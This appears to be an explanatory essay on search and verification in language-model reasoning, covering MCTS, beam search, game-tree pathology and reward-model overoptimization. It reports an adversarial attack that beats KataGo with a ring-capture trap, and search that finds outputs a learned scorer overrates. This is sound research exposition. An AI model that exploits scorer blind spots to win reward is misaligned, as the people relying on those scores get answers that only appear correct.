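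High coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right solution. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Methods that chose a solution without the answer key improved much less, with the largest gain being from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick explain why this can happen with majority voting. If a model reaches the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, 20 samples almost certainly include the right answer, but the vote becomes more likely to choose the wrong one as the number of samples grows.

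Training can change p itself, though whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows coverage is a separate question.

### Many easy steps or one hard one

A search that judges steps can reach solutions that are too rare to turn up in complete samples. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, describe the difference with two coverage coefficients. Both compare the generator π with an ideal generator π*. When solutions are simply right or wrong, π* writes only the right ones, in the same proportions as π does. Then:

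- The sequence-level coefficient is the largest value of π*(y)/π(y) over complete solutions y. It equals 1/p, the average number of complete attempts needed for one success.
- The action-level coefficient is the largest value of π*(a | s)/π(a | s) over single steps. It equals the largest factor by which any one step raises the policy value.

A lower coverage coefficient means better coverage. Finding a correct solution by sampling whole solutions takes time that grows with the sequence-level coefficient. If an exact value function guides each step, the time grows with the action-level coefficient multiplied by the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

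One of their examples uses texts made of the letters a, b and c, which the generator picks with equal probability. A text is correct if it contains no c. A 100-letter text is correct with probability (2/3)¹⁰⁰, so the sequence-level coefficient is about 4 × 10¹⁷. The ideal generator picks a and b with probability 1/2 each instead of 1/3, so the action-level coefficient is 1.5. Guided sampling therefore needs on the order of 150 draws.

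The saving disappears if the difficulty lies in a single step. Suppose a proof depends on an unusual substitution that the model writes once in a million attempts, and the rest is routine. Both coefficients are then about a million. An evaluator would recognise the substitution immediately, but the model would still need about a million attempts to produce it. Step-by-step search extends a generator's reach most on long problems where the generator is fairly likely to produce each step.

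The saving also depends on the value function being exact. Small errors can build up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues address this problem with an algorithm that sometimes deletes steps it has already written.

### One idea under several counts

The steps that do enter the tree may be less varied than they look. MCTS uses visit counts to measure how well each branch has been explored, but a text search treats every wording as a separate branch. Visits to equivalent steps are therefore split between branches, which Zhang and colleagues call count fragmentation. In one of their search trees, branches A and B make the same substitution in different words and reach the same quadratic equation, while branch C uses a different method. The search has visited A eight times and B and C once each. With the UCT rule and a constant of 1, the exploration bonus is 0.54 for A and 1.52 for both B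 and C, so the new method gets no larger bonus than a rewording of the old one. If A and B shared a count of nine, B's bonus would drop to 0.51.

Zhang and colleagues worked out how much this adds to the search's regret, the reward it loses through inferior choices. They began with a bandit problem in which the actions fall into groups, like different wordings of the same idea. All actions in a group have the same distribution of rewards. Group c contains m_c actions, and its average reward is Δ_c below that of the best action. After T trials, the leading part of the regret, summed over all groups except the best, is

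with separate counts: 2 · ln T · Σ m_c/Δ_c
with shared counts: 2 · ln T · Σ 1/Δ_c

If every inferior group contains m actions, separate counts lead to m times as much regret as shared counts. For one inferior idea with ten wordings and a gap of 0.2, the leading term of the regret after 10,000 trials is about 921 with separate counts and 92 with shared ones. Each wording keeps its own average reward in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the exploration bonus.

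A second theorem extends the result to UCT in a finite, fixed tree with a definite reward at each end point. The theorem holds when equivalent actions lead to identical subtrees and every state has a single best action with no equivalents. Keeping separate counts for equivalent actions then adds to the regret at each state along the best path, and the ratio again approaches m as the number of simulations grows.

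Reasoning with a language model doesn't meet these conditions exactly. A good idea usually has several wordings, but two wordings rarely have identical continuations. The shared-count rule also requires the groups in advance, and finding them is the hard part in practice. The theorem describes the limit of very many simulations, while Zhang and colleagues run at most 128. Domshlak and Feldman's objection to bandit formulas also applies here, since only a solver's final choice needs to be good.

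The result is also specific to UCT's bonus. Under PUCT, the wordings divide the idea's prior among them. Six wordings with a prior of 0.1 each together get about as many visits as one wording with a prior of 0.6, so the total number of visits doesn't have to grow m-fold.

### Learning what counts as familiar

Zhang and colleagues' system, LPC-MCTS, replaces the visit counts with learned estimates, or pseudo-counts. It derives them from the language model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. Each time a representation comes up, the program flips 20 coins, records the results as +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict them from the representation. The flips are random, so the network's best prediction is each coin's average result so far for that representation. After one occurrence, that average is +1 or −1, and its square is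 1. After n occurrences, the square is 1/n on average, so the program can estimate the count from the size of the network's output. Similar representations produce similar outputs, so a visit to one wording can also raise the count of another.

The tests used five sets of competition mathematics problems, and the score was the average accuracy of 16 solutions from each search tree. Each model was first trained with LPC-MCTS, then kept fixed while only the counts the search used were changed.

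| Model | Ordinary visit counts | Learned pseudo-counts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.00% | 32.79% | 3.79 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.79% | 66.50% | 2.71 points |

In a separate timing test, the search with pseudo-counts generated 42% fewer tokens with the first model and 22% fewer with the second, but took about as long. On questions that required looking up documents, the gains were only 0.58 and 0.45 points. The search trees for those questions averaged the equivalent of 1.8 different first branches, compared with 4.1 in mathematics, so there was less exploration to redistribute.

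These gains show that a bonus for unfamiliar reasoning worked better than a bonus for rarely visited text, but they do not directly test the theorem. The small network stops learning before the test begins, so its counts reflect what was familiar in training and do not change as the search visits branches of a new problem. Branches with the same reasoning pattern also share counts only weakly. In a check with the network still learning, 16 updates on one branch raised the pseudo-count of a sibling with the same pattern by only 5.5% and lowered that of a sibling with a different pattern by 3.2%.

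### Merging states that mean the same

Game programs avoid much of this duplication with their tables of stored positions, known as transposition tables. Merging is safe because identical positions have identical futures. (Chess programs also have to keep track of a few facts that the board doesn't show, such as whether a player may still castle.)

Text has no such exact test for whether two states are the same, except in puzzles with a compact state. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (Cheng, 2026) groups states in the Game of 24 by the numbers that remain and the operations used so far. This is stricter than a transposition table, which would ignore the operations. For example, starting from 1, 11, 11 and 13, both 11 × 1 and 11 ÷ 1 leave 11, 11 and 13, but the two resulting states stay in separate groups because the operations differ.

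Cheng's search lowers a state's score by a penalty that grows with the number of times the search has chosen the state's group. With the same search budget, this raised success on the Game of 24 from 43% to 65% for Qwen3-27B and from 66% to 72% for GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4, success fell from 67% to 61%, because a fixed penalty also drives the search away from good ideas. Weakening the penalty for groups with high scores raised GPT-4's success rate to 70%.

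For ordinary prose, the program needs another model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Cheng groups lines of reasoning about mystery stories and similar puzzles if they predict the same answer and a language model finds their main hypotheses compatible. By this measure, Tree of Thoughts explored only 38 different strategies for every 100 states it generated. *MedCoast* (2026) found similar repetition in biomedical question answering. It took 600 sampled solutions of about ten steps each and merged the steps into a tree of roughly 1,500 to 2,400 nodes, depending on how similar two steps had to be to count as the same.

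*Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) merged sentences such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7" by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In MCTS, this cut the average number of tokens per problem from 10,700 to 3,030 on GSM8K and from 59,000 to 20,300 on MATH, and accuracy rose slightly on both. The method merges only alternatives for the same next step, so it doesn't detect when two different routes lead to the same state.

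Merging two different steps by mistake can discard the correct line of reasoning. The standard embedding model was often insensitive to numbers, so it could easily treat "8 × 12 = 96" and "8 × 12 = 86" as the same step. Wang and colleagues trained it further on pairs of steps. They labelled two steps as equivalent if swapping one for the other barely changed the probabilities of what the language model wrote next. On GSM8K, this raised the correlation between the model's similarity scores and human judgments from 0.46 to 0.88, but on the harder MATH problems the correlation reached only 0.66.

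Lee and colleagues merge two steps if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other. The merged step gets the sum of their priors and a single visit count. With Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, their search used 83 model calls per problem and reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 128 calls and 82.5% for RAP. But a majority vote over ten separate solutions scored 84.5%, so on these problems merging mainly made a compute-heavy search less wasteful.

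*Chopping Trees* (2025) also merges similar steps during the search. When two solutions contain an equivalent step, *ChainPrune* (2026) joins the start of one to the best continuation of the other. It argues that this is safe because, after such a step, the model attends mostly to the most recent text. This guarantee is weaker than the one in chess because a language model's next sentence can depend on everything before it, including the wording. Two texts that establish the same facts can therefore have different chances of leading to the right answer.

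## Why more search with an imperfect scorer can give worse answers

Cobbe and colleagues' best-of-N results got worse beyond 400 solutions per problem, and Snell and colleagues' beam search got worse on easy problems as its budget grew. By the early 1980s, game researchers had already seen more search lead to worse choices, and their explanations help separate the faults of a scorer from the faults of a search.

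### Lookahead pathology in games

Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently discovered that there are infinitely many games in which searching deeper with minimax leads to worse play, as Zuckerman et al. recount. Researchers call this lookahead pathology. Nau demonstrated it in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), using a game that Judea Pearl had invented to measure the efficiency of search procedures.

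Pearl's game starts from a board with a random 1 or 0 in each square. Two players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, one always cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until a single square remains. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. The obvious evaluator counts the 1s still on the board. Nau looked at positions where one of the two moves wins and the other loses, so a random guess is right half the time. The table gives the chance of choosing the winning move with 14 moves left. It also covers a variant with the same moves and evaluator, in which neighbouring positions have similar values.

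| Moves searched ahead | Pearl's game | Variant with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, a 12-move search is no better than a coin toss, although a 13-move search reaches far enough to always be right. With only three moves left, the evaluator picks the winning move 95% of the time after looking one move ahead, so poor late-game evaluation doesn't explain the failure. The deeper searches did worse even though they used more accurate estimates.

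In Beal's model, every position offers two moves, the values of different positions are independent, and the evaluator mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10% of the time. A position is lost if both moves lead to a win for the opponent, so a one-level search misjudges it if the evaluator is wrong about either resulting position, which happens 19% of the time. For won positions the error falls to about 7%, but in a balanced game the overall rate still rises, from 10% to about 12% after one level of minimax, 14% after two and 16% after three. It rises because taking a maximum tends to select positions the evaluator has overrated, and taking a minimum tends to select those it has underrated.

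Real games mostly escape this pathology. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) attributes this to the fact that a single move changes a position's value only a little. The positions just after an evenly balanced one are therefore also balanced, and the clearly won and clearly lost ones lie further down, where the evaluator is less likely to confuse them. A model with real-valued positions and evenly spread noise showed no pathology even when neighbouring positions had no similarity. The pathology reappeared when Luštrek allowed only a few distinct values.

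*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) compared the proposed causes of pathology in simulations. The three that mattered most were many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluator that returned few distinct values. The paper also found situations where looking ahead led to worse decisions in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile puzzle.

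Luštrek found a mild but common form of pathology, in which more search gives worse answers, when programs searched for paths on maps from commercial computer games. Researchers disagree about which evaluators prevent it. According to *Thinking Too Much*, work on synthetic trees favoured optimistic evaluators, while experiments on the 8-puzzle favoured pessimistic ones. The 8-puzzle is relevant to reasoning because neither involves an opponent.

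For written reasoning, two of the three factors make extra search more likely to hurt. The number of possible next steps is enormous, and a prompted judge that answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" can return only three values. The third factor makes harm less likely, because most steps barely change the chance of success, so a partial solution is usually close in value to its neighbours.

### When the search rule is at fault

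Minimax pathology depends on an evaluator that makes mistakes. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proved that UCT can also choose worse moves with more search, even when its evaluator makes no mistakes. They generated artificial two-player games in which every position is a win or a loss. When the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate.

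With γ = 1 and two moves per position, all positions one move after the right choice are still won, compared with half of those one move after the wrong choice, a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap then halves at every level because each player has chances to go wrong further down, so it falls to 25 points, then 12.5, and about 3 by the fifth level. Meanwhile, the number of positions doubles at every level, so the deepest ones dominate the average. If the search fills the tree evenly to ten levels, averaging reduces the difference between the right and wrong moves from 50 points to about half a point, which a partly filled bottom level can hide.

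The theorem applies when γ = 1 and the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is the number of positions searched. For N = 100 that minimum is about 330, compared with the usual value of about 1.4. A constant this large makes UCT explore almost evenly. In experiments with imperfect evaluators, UCT also got worse with more search at much smaller constants. At γ = 1 this happened whatever the other settings. At γ = 0.9 it happened mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared.

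Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that in 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move would change the result. The effect therefore isn't confined to absurd games, though they did not show that UCT plays chess worse with more time. Reasoning probably has a lower critical rate, since a model can often take back a wrong step. The theorem also doesn't cover single-player problems, but it does show that worse results with more search aren't enough to prove that the scorer is bad.

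### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

The strongest evidence that search can fail to correct a scorer's errors comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program built on AlphaGo Zero's methods and far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and it learned only from games against a fixed copy. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

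The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

More search helped KataGo, but surprisingly little. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is already enough to make KataGo superhuman. The attacker still won 82% when KataGo searched a million positions and 72% when it searched ten million, although these two figures come from only 50 games each. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

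Averaging cannot cancel this error if the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position where it is still standing. The search then gets contrary evidence only from lines that reach the capture, which the policy is unlikely to explore. However, Wang and colleagues found that KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training. The original attacker stopped winning, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers that succeeded. *Beyond the Board* reports that one of them won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 positions per move and 27% at 65,536. Another won 56% of games against the stronger May 2024 network even at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also tried training the attacker and the defender alternately for nine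 rounds, and replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. New attackers beat both versions, again with rings. The researchers suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program never meets an opponent that chooses its moves differently.

Even when nobody is trying to trap a language model, as when it works through an algebra problem, a search that generates many candidates and keeps those with the highest scores finds texts that the scorer overrates as readily as good ones. The search therefore has some of the same effect as an attacker looking for the scorer's errors.

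### Drawing until one passes, and cutting at every step

A simple calculation shows why high coverage may be of little use. Suppose that a generator is right 20% of the time, and that a scorer passes 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The program draws solutions until one passes, and returns it. Out of 100 draws, 18 right solutions and 8 wrong ones would pass, so the answer is right 18 times in 26, or about 69% of the time. In general, if the generator is right with probability g, and the scorer passes right solutions with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the returned answer is right with probability

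g·t / (g·t + (1 − g)·f)

The formula does not include the number of draws because the program stops at the first solution that passes. Sixteen draws contain a correct solution 97% of the time, but accuracy stays at about 69% whether the program is allowed 16 draws or 16,000.

If the generator is right only 1% of the time, the same scorer would pass 9 right solutions and 99 wrong ones out of 1,000 draws, so only about 8% of the solutions that pass would be right. To get back to 69%, the scorer would have to pass only 0.4% of wrong solutions instead of 10%. A scorer with the same error rates can therefore work well on easy problems but fail on hard ones, because the generator produces more wrong solutions to hard problems.

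A second scorer with the same error rates would raise the 69% to about 95% if the two scorers' mistakes were independent. Running the same scorer twice would not raise it that much, and two scorers with similar training data are likely to share many mistakes.

A search that discards partial solutions can also lose every line that leads to a right answer, and this risk grows with each step. Suppose that at every step the scorer has a 95% chance of keeping at least one such line. The chance that one survives 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Raising that to 90% would require about 99.5% reliability per step. Beam search has this problem, but MCTS can lose less by returning to earlier branches if the scores eventually lead it back to them.

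### Three experiments with reasoning

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH. The study used two 7-billion-parameter generators and two kinds of scorer, one trained to predict the final result and one trained on step labels. Each line in the beam had eight candidate continuations at every step. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions and were compared on coverage, so neither had to pick a final answer.

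With one finished solution, beam search was well ahead of plain sampling, by more than 20 points on GSM8K with the step-trained scorer. Plain sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, beam search with the result-trained scorer fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. Beam search did worse at the larger counts even though it had generated and discarded many more steps than plain sampling.

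The losses were largest on the hardest problems, where search should have helped most. With one of the generators and the result-trained scorer, beam search at 32 solutions trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the gap on that level grew to 33 points.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the searches that failed when guided by the result-trained scorer. They counted a partial solution as promising if at least one of several completions (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failures, the search had promising candidates at some step and dropped all of them. Generating more candidates for a beam of fixed width did not help and sometimes lowered coverage.

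The failed selections support their view that the scorer was at fault. But the search rule also contributed, because it permanently discarded whatever the scorer wrongly rejected, and wider beams came closer to what a perfect selector would have achieved. Coverage also somewhat favours plain sampling because it rewards variety, and independent solutions vary more than a beam's survivors, which often share their first steps. A user who needs a single answer could get the full benefit of that variety only with a reliable way to choose.

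In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) made the program choose among its solutions. They tested one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with a process reward model from the same family, on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8, which picked the solution whose last step scored highest, averaged 72.7%. The best tree search, a form of beam search, averaged 71.9%, and MCTS averaged 71.2%. These differences are not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of eight solutions was right for 79.8% of problems, so a better scorer could have raised the best-of-8 result.

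The scores were less informative earlier in a solution. Their correlation with whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on kinds of problems that the scorer had not been trained on. Best-of-8 and MCTS used only the scores of finished solutions, which were the most reliable. When a search that always followed the best-scored next step could choose among 20 candidates instead of 6, its accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%. If the scorer had ranked steps well, the wider choice should have raised accuracy.

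A poor search rule can also give worse answers. In the same experiment, greedy best-first search, which always extends the unfinished text with the highest score anywhere in the tree, averaged 46.0%. Unlike the other searches, it finished far fewer solutions than best-of-8. The scorer's errors limited all the methods, but they can't explain a 25-point gap between two searches that used the same scorer.

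Ugadiarov and colleagues tested the search rule more directly by changing it while keeping the same generator and scorer. The table shows accuracy at three budgets for an AlphaZero-style search and for ReSCALE, their revised version. The generator was Llama 2 7B, an old model.

| Task and budget | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, up to 2,000 tokens | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K, 6,000–8,000 tokens | 56.7% | 57.9% |
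| GSM8K, 16,000–18,000 tokens | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, up to 2,000 tokens | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24, 2,000–4,000 tokens | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24, 4,000–6,000 tokens | 82.9% | 85.3% |

Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees behind wrong answers and found that the original search had spent most of its visits on a few first steps, then chosen the most visited one. Larger search budgets made the imbalance worse. Splitting visits between rewordings of one idea may also distort the counts. Playing the most visited move protected AlphaGo against moves whose average scores were high by luck, but in these trees a high count could just mean that the search had favored that step early on.

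ReSCALE uses sequential halving to divide simulations among the candidate steps at the root. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, it runs one simulation for each candidate and drops the worse half. It then runs two for each of the remaining four, drops two, and runs four for each of the last two. This prevents all the simulations from going to one promising step before the others have been adequately tested. ReSCALE also adds random noise to the priors so that the candidates vary. In a separate test on GSM8K, accuracy was 60.1% with both changes. It fell by 4.7 points without sequential halving and by 1.7 points without the noise.

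The decline was therefore mostly due to the search rule, since accuracy rose with more search when a different rule used the same scores. But it rose slowly. ReSCALE gained about three points on GSM8K from using roughly ten times as many tokens. A better rule can keep a search from wasting the information in the scores, but it cannot add to that information.

### How small errors grow with length

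Rohatgi and colleagues analysed what happens when a program uses a slightly wrong value function to choose each step. They treat generation as sampling, where the aim is to produce each finished solution y with probability proportional to π(y) · R(y). Here π(y) is the generator's probability of writing y, and R(y) is its true score. If right solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0, sampling this way gives their ideal generator, which writes only right solutions. With an exact value function V, the program can sample this way one step at a time by choosing step a after text s with probability proportional to π(a | s) · V(s, a).

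In their example with the letters a, b and c, a text is right if it contains no c, so the ideal sampler picks a and b equally often. If the value function overrates every text ending in a by 10%, the sampler picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. Over 100 letters, it writes about 52 a's instead of 50, a small difference given that chance alone often causes a deviation of 5. Over 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000. That difference is nearly five times the usual chance deviation of 50, so the sampler's texts hardly overlap with the ones it should produce. The distance from the ideal grows with the error multiplied by the square root of the length.

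All of these texts are still right, because the value function gives zero to any text with a c in it, but the sampler produces them in the wrong proportions. In a second example, the errors also lower the score. Each step is a 0 or a 1, and the score rises with the share of 1s. The value function rates the text as it stood before the latest step, so it gives both options the same value. As a result, the sampler writes 1s half the time, while the ideal sampler in this example would write them 73% of the time.

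The late value function does contain useful information, but it arrives after the program has made its choice. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the program go back. Their algorithm, VGB, takes a random walk over partial texts. From text s, it can do one of two things:

- add a step a, with weight π(a | s) · V̂(s, a);
- delete the last step, with weight V̂(s).

Here V̂ is the imperfect value function. At each turn, the program stays where it is with probability 1/2, and otherwise picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. It differs from ordinary step-by-step sampling only in these pauses and the option to delete.

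The errors cancel because V̂(s) affects both the weight for entering s and the weight for leaving it backwards. If the value function overrates a text by 10%, both weights are 10% too high. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between s and (s, a) equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to π(s, a) · V̂(s, a), where π(s, a) is the generator's probability of writing that whole text. A finished text y links only to the text before its last step, so the walk visits y in proportion to π(y) · V̂(y). If the program can score finished texts exactly, V̂(y) equals R(y), and the walk visits finished texts in the right proportions no matter how wrong the values of unfinished texts are.

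Errors in those intermediate values make the walk slower instead of less accurate. If V̂ is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the number of moves in a run grows as H² · (1 + ε)⁴ for a text of H steps, ignoring logarithms. A run may also stop in the middle of a text, and the program then has to restart, so the total grows roughly as H³. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a change that reduces this to H². For 100 steps, even H² is 10,000 moves, compared with 100 steps for a sampler that never backtracks. On hard problems, that may still take far less computation than sampling whole solutions until one is right.

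The guarantee requires exact scores for finished texts. If a learned scorer supplies those too, its mistakes about finished texts affect the walk's output, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors at intermediate steps still do not build up with length. They also show that step-by-step sampling does not amplify the errors of a wrong value function if it is the exact value function for some other scoring of finished texts.

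The experiments so far are small. On strings of nested brackets, VGB achieved combinations of accuracy and variety that the simpler methods did not match with a similar number of generator calls. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote tests for a Python function, VGB reproduced the correct distribution of test lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, but it was no better at reproducing the distribution of data types. Most of the benefits required extra computation, and none of the tasks resembles a long mathematical argument.

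### Over-optimising a learned score

Best-of-N makes no intermediate choices, so errors cannot build up along a solution. It can still get worse with more samples, because the highest score becomes more likely to be a mistake. Suppose that 20% of a generator's solutions are right, 79% are wrong in ways the scorer detects, and 1% are wrong but score higher than any right solution. Best-of-N then succeeds if the sample contains at least one right solution and none of the overrated ones, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N.

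| N | Coverage | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 57% |
| 16 | 97% | 83% |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | 53% |
| 256 | Over 99.9% | 8% |

Given a random pair of one right and one wrong solution, this scorer would choose correctly almost 99% of the time, so a developer who tested it only on such pairs would not foresee what happens at N = 256. Cobbe and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the decline beyond 400 solutions: the search eventually finds solutions that fool the scorer.

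Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected outputs by a smaller model's score and checked them with the large one. As selection became stricter, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

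They measured strictness by how far the selected outputs depart from what the generator would normally write. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-N is about log N − (N − 1)/N. It grows slowly, from 1.8 at N = 16 to 5.9 at N = 1,000. If d is its square root, the true score under best-of-N followed the curve

gain = d · (α − β · d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models, and those with more training data, could withstand more selection before the true score fell.

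One remedy is to use several reward models and trust only what they agree on. Coste and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this greatly reduced the problem for best-of-N. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that it helped but left some errors, because all the models in a group sometimes overrate the same kind of text. As with the two scorers above, the benefit depends on how independent the models' mistakes are.

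### Sampling in proportion to the score

A program can pick a candidate at random, with better chances for higher scores, instead of always taking the highest-scored one. Particle methods do this at every step. They keep a fixed number of partial solutions, called particles, and extend each by one step. They then draw the same number from the extended particles with replacement, each with probability proportional to its score.

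In the cookie problem, the four first steps have scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. A beam with room for two keeps the first two and permanently drops the others. A particle method draws four times with probabilities of 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, so the step that scored 0.3 has a 48% chance of being drawn at least once. If the scorer has underrated that step, the search may still recover. However, the method also spends some of its effort on steps that were rightly scored low, and it can't recover a line that has disappeared from all the particles, whereas VGB can return to an earlier text by deleting what came after it. Rohatgi and colleagues cite experiments with particle methods by Puri and colleagues (2025) as evidence that sampling handles imperfect process scorers better. They also prove that even when the value function is exact, methods designed to maximise the score can end up with lower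 scores than sampling methods.

A bad scorer can still do harm when solutions are sampled. In the example with the overrated solutions, suppose right solutions score 0.8, overrated ones 1.0 and the rest 0.1. A common scheme weights each solution by exp(score/β), where a smaller β increases the relative weight of high scores.

| β | Chance that the returned answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
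| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 27% |

Accuracy rises and then falls as β shrinks, as it did when N grew. Each additional sample in best-of-N makes the selection stricter, whereas with sampling, β sets the strictness and more computation only brings the results closer to the chosen distribution. A developer who has found a good β on problems with known answers can therefore increase the budget without making the selection stricter, although the best β may differ for harder problems, where correct solutions are rarer.

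## Whether judging a solution is easier than producing one

Generating many candidates and then choosing among them makes sense if judging a solution is easier than producing one, and people often treat that as obvious. The full argument needs four premises:

1. There is a test of success.
2. Applying the test costs less than finding a solution.
3. The test is accurate on the candidates that this particular generator submits.
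4. Passing the test is what the user wanted.

All four hold for a finished game of Go. The rules settle who won, counting takes a moment, no style of play can make the count wrong, and the players wanted to win. Accuracy is in doubt while the game is still being played. KataGo's network judged ordinary positions very well but misjudged the rings of stones that its attacker had learned to set up.

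Much of what people ask of language models has no agreed test. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of use is open-ended work such as creative writing, advice and brainstorming. Competition mathematics is easier to test, though not always with a simple program. If a problem asks for a number, a program can compare it with the answer on file. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, but a simple program can't apply their standard to ordinary prose. Unless someone translates the proof into a formal language for a proof checker, another reader has to judge it, and in recent systems that reader is a language model.

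### The argument from P and NP

The usual argument that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from the theory of computation. Roughly, a problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and in P if a program can also find a solution that quickly. If P and NP are different, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but that no program can find quickly in every case. Motwani and colleagues state the argument in this conditional form. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, write that for many problems finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one, but the argument supports this only if P and NP differ.

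Sudoku is a standard example of a problem where checking a solution is easier than producing one. To check a completed 9 by 9 grid, a program reads nine cells in each of 27 rows, columns and boxes, or 243 readings. If 51 cells are blank, there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill them, about 5 × 10⁴⁸. As grids get larger, the number of fillings grows much faster than the number of readings.

However, the argument is about the worst case. Ordinary programs solve newspaper Sudokus in a fraction of a second, because the puzzles people set have structure that a solver can use. The argument also assumes a test that makes no mistakes, and it does not imply anything about which tasks are easy for a particular language model.

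When a task has many right answers, producing one can be easier than judging one. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, since one line that prints a word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. Judging is harder here because a judge has to handle every answer it receives, while a generator can produce whichever answer is easiest. Proofs are a milder case. A student needs only one proof of a theorem, but an examiner has to follow every student's attempt, including wrong ones that closely resemble a known proof.

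A verifier in a search can avoid some of this work by rejecting any solution it can't check. For the halting problem, it could accept only programs without loops. It would reject many correct answers, but this does little harm to the search if correct answers are common.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the question into a measurement. A generator answers each question many times, a judge scores the answers, and the program keeps those that score well enough. When answers are simply right or wrong, the generation-verification gap is

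gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

A generator that is right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one percentage point, however good the judge is. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the share of wrong answers to that question and then averages the results.

A judge produces a positive gap whenever it passes right answers more often than wrong ones, even if it is much less accurate than the generator, so a positive gap doesn't show that judging is easier. Suppose a judge passes 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which makes it 70% accurate. If the generator is right 95% of the time, 97.8% of the answers that pass are right, which is a gap of 2.8 points and a relative gap of 56%. If the generator is right 20% of the time, the same judge produces a gap of 16.8 points but a relative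 gap of only 21%.

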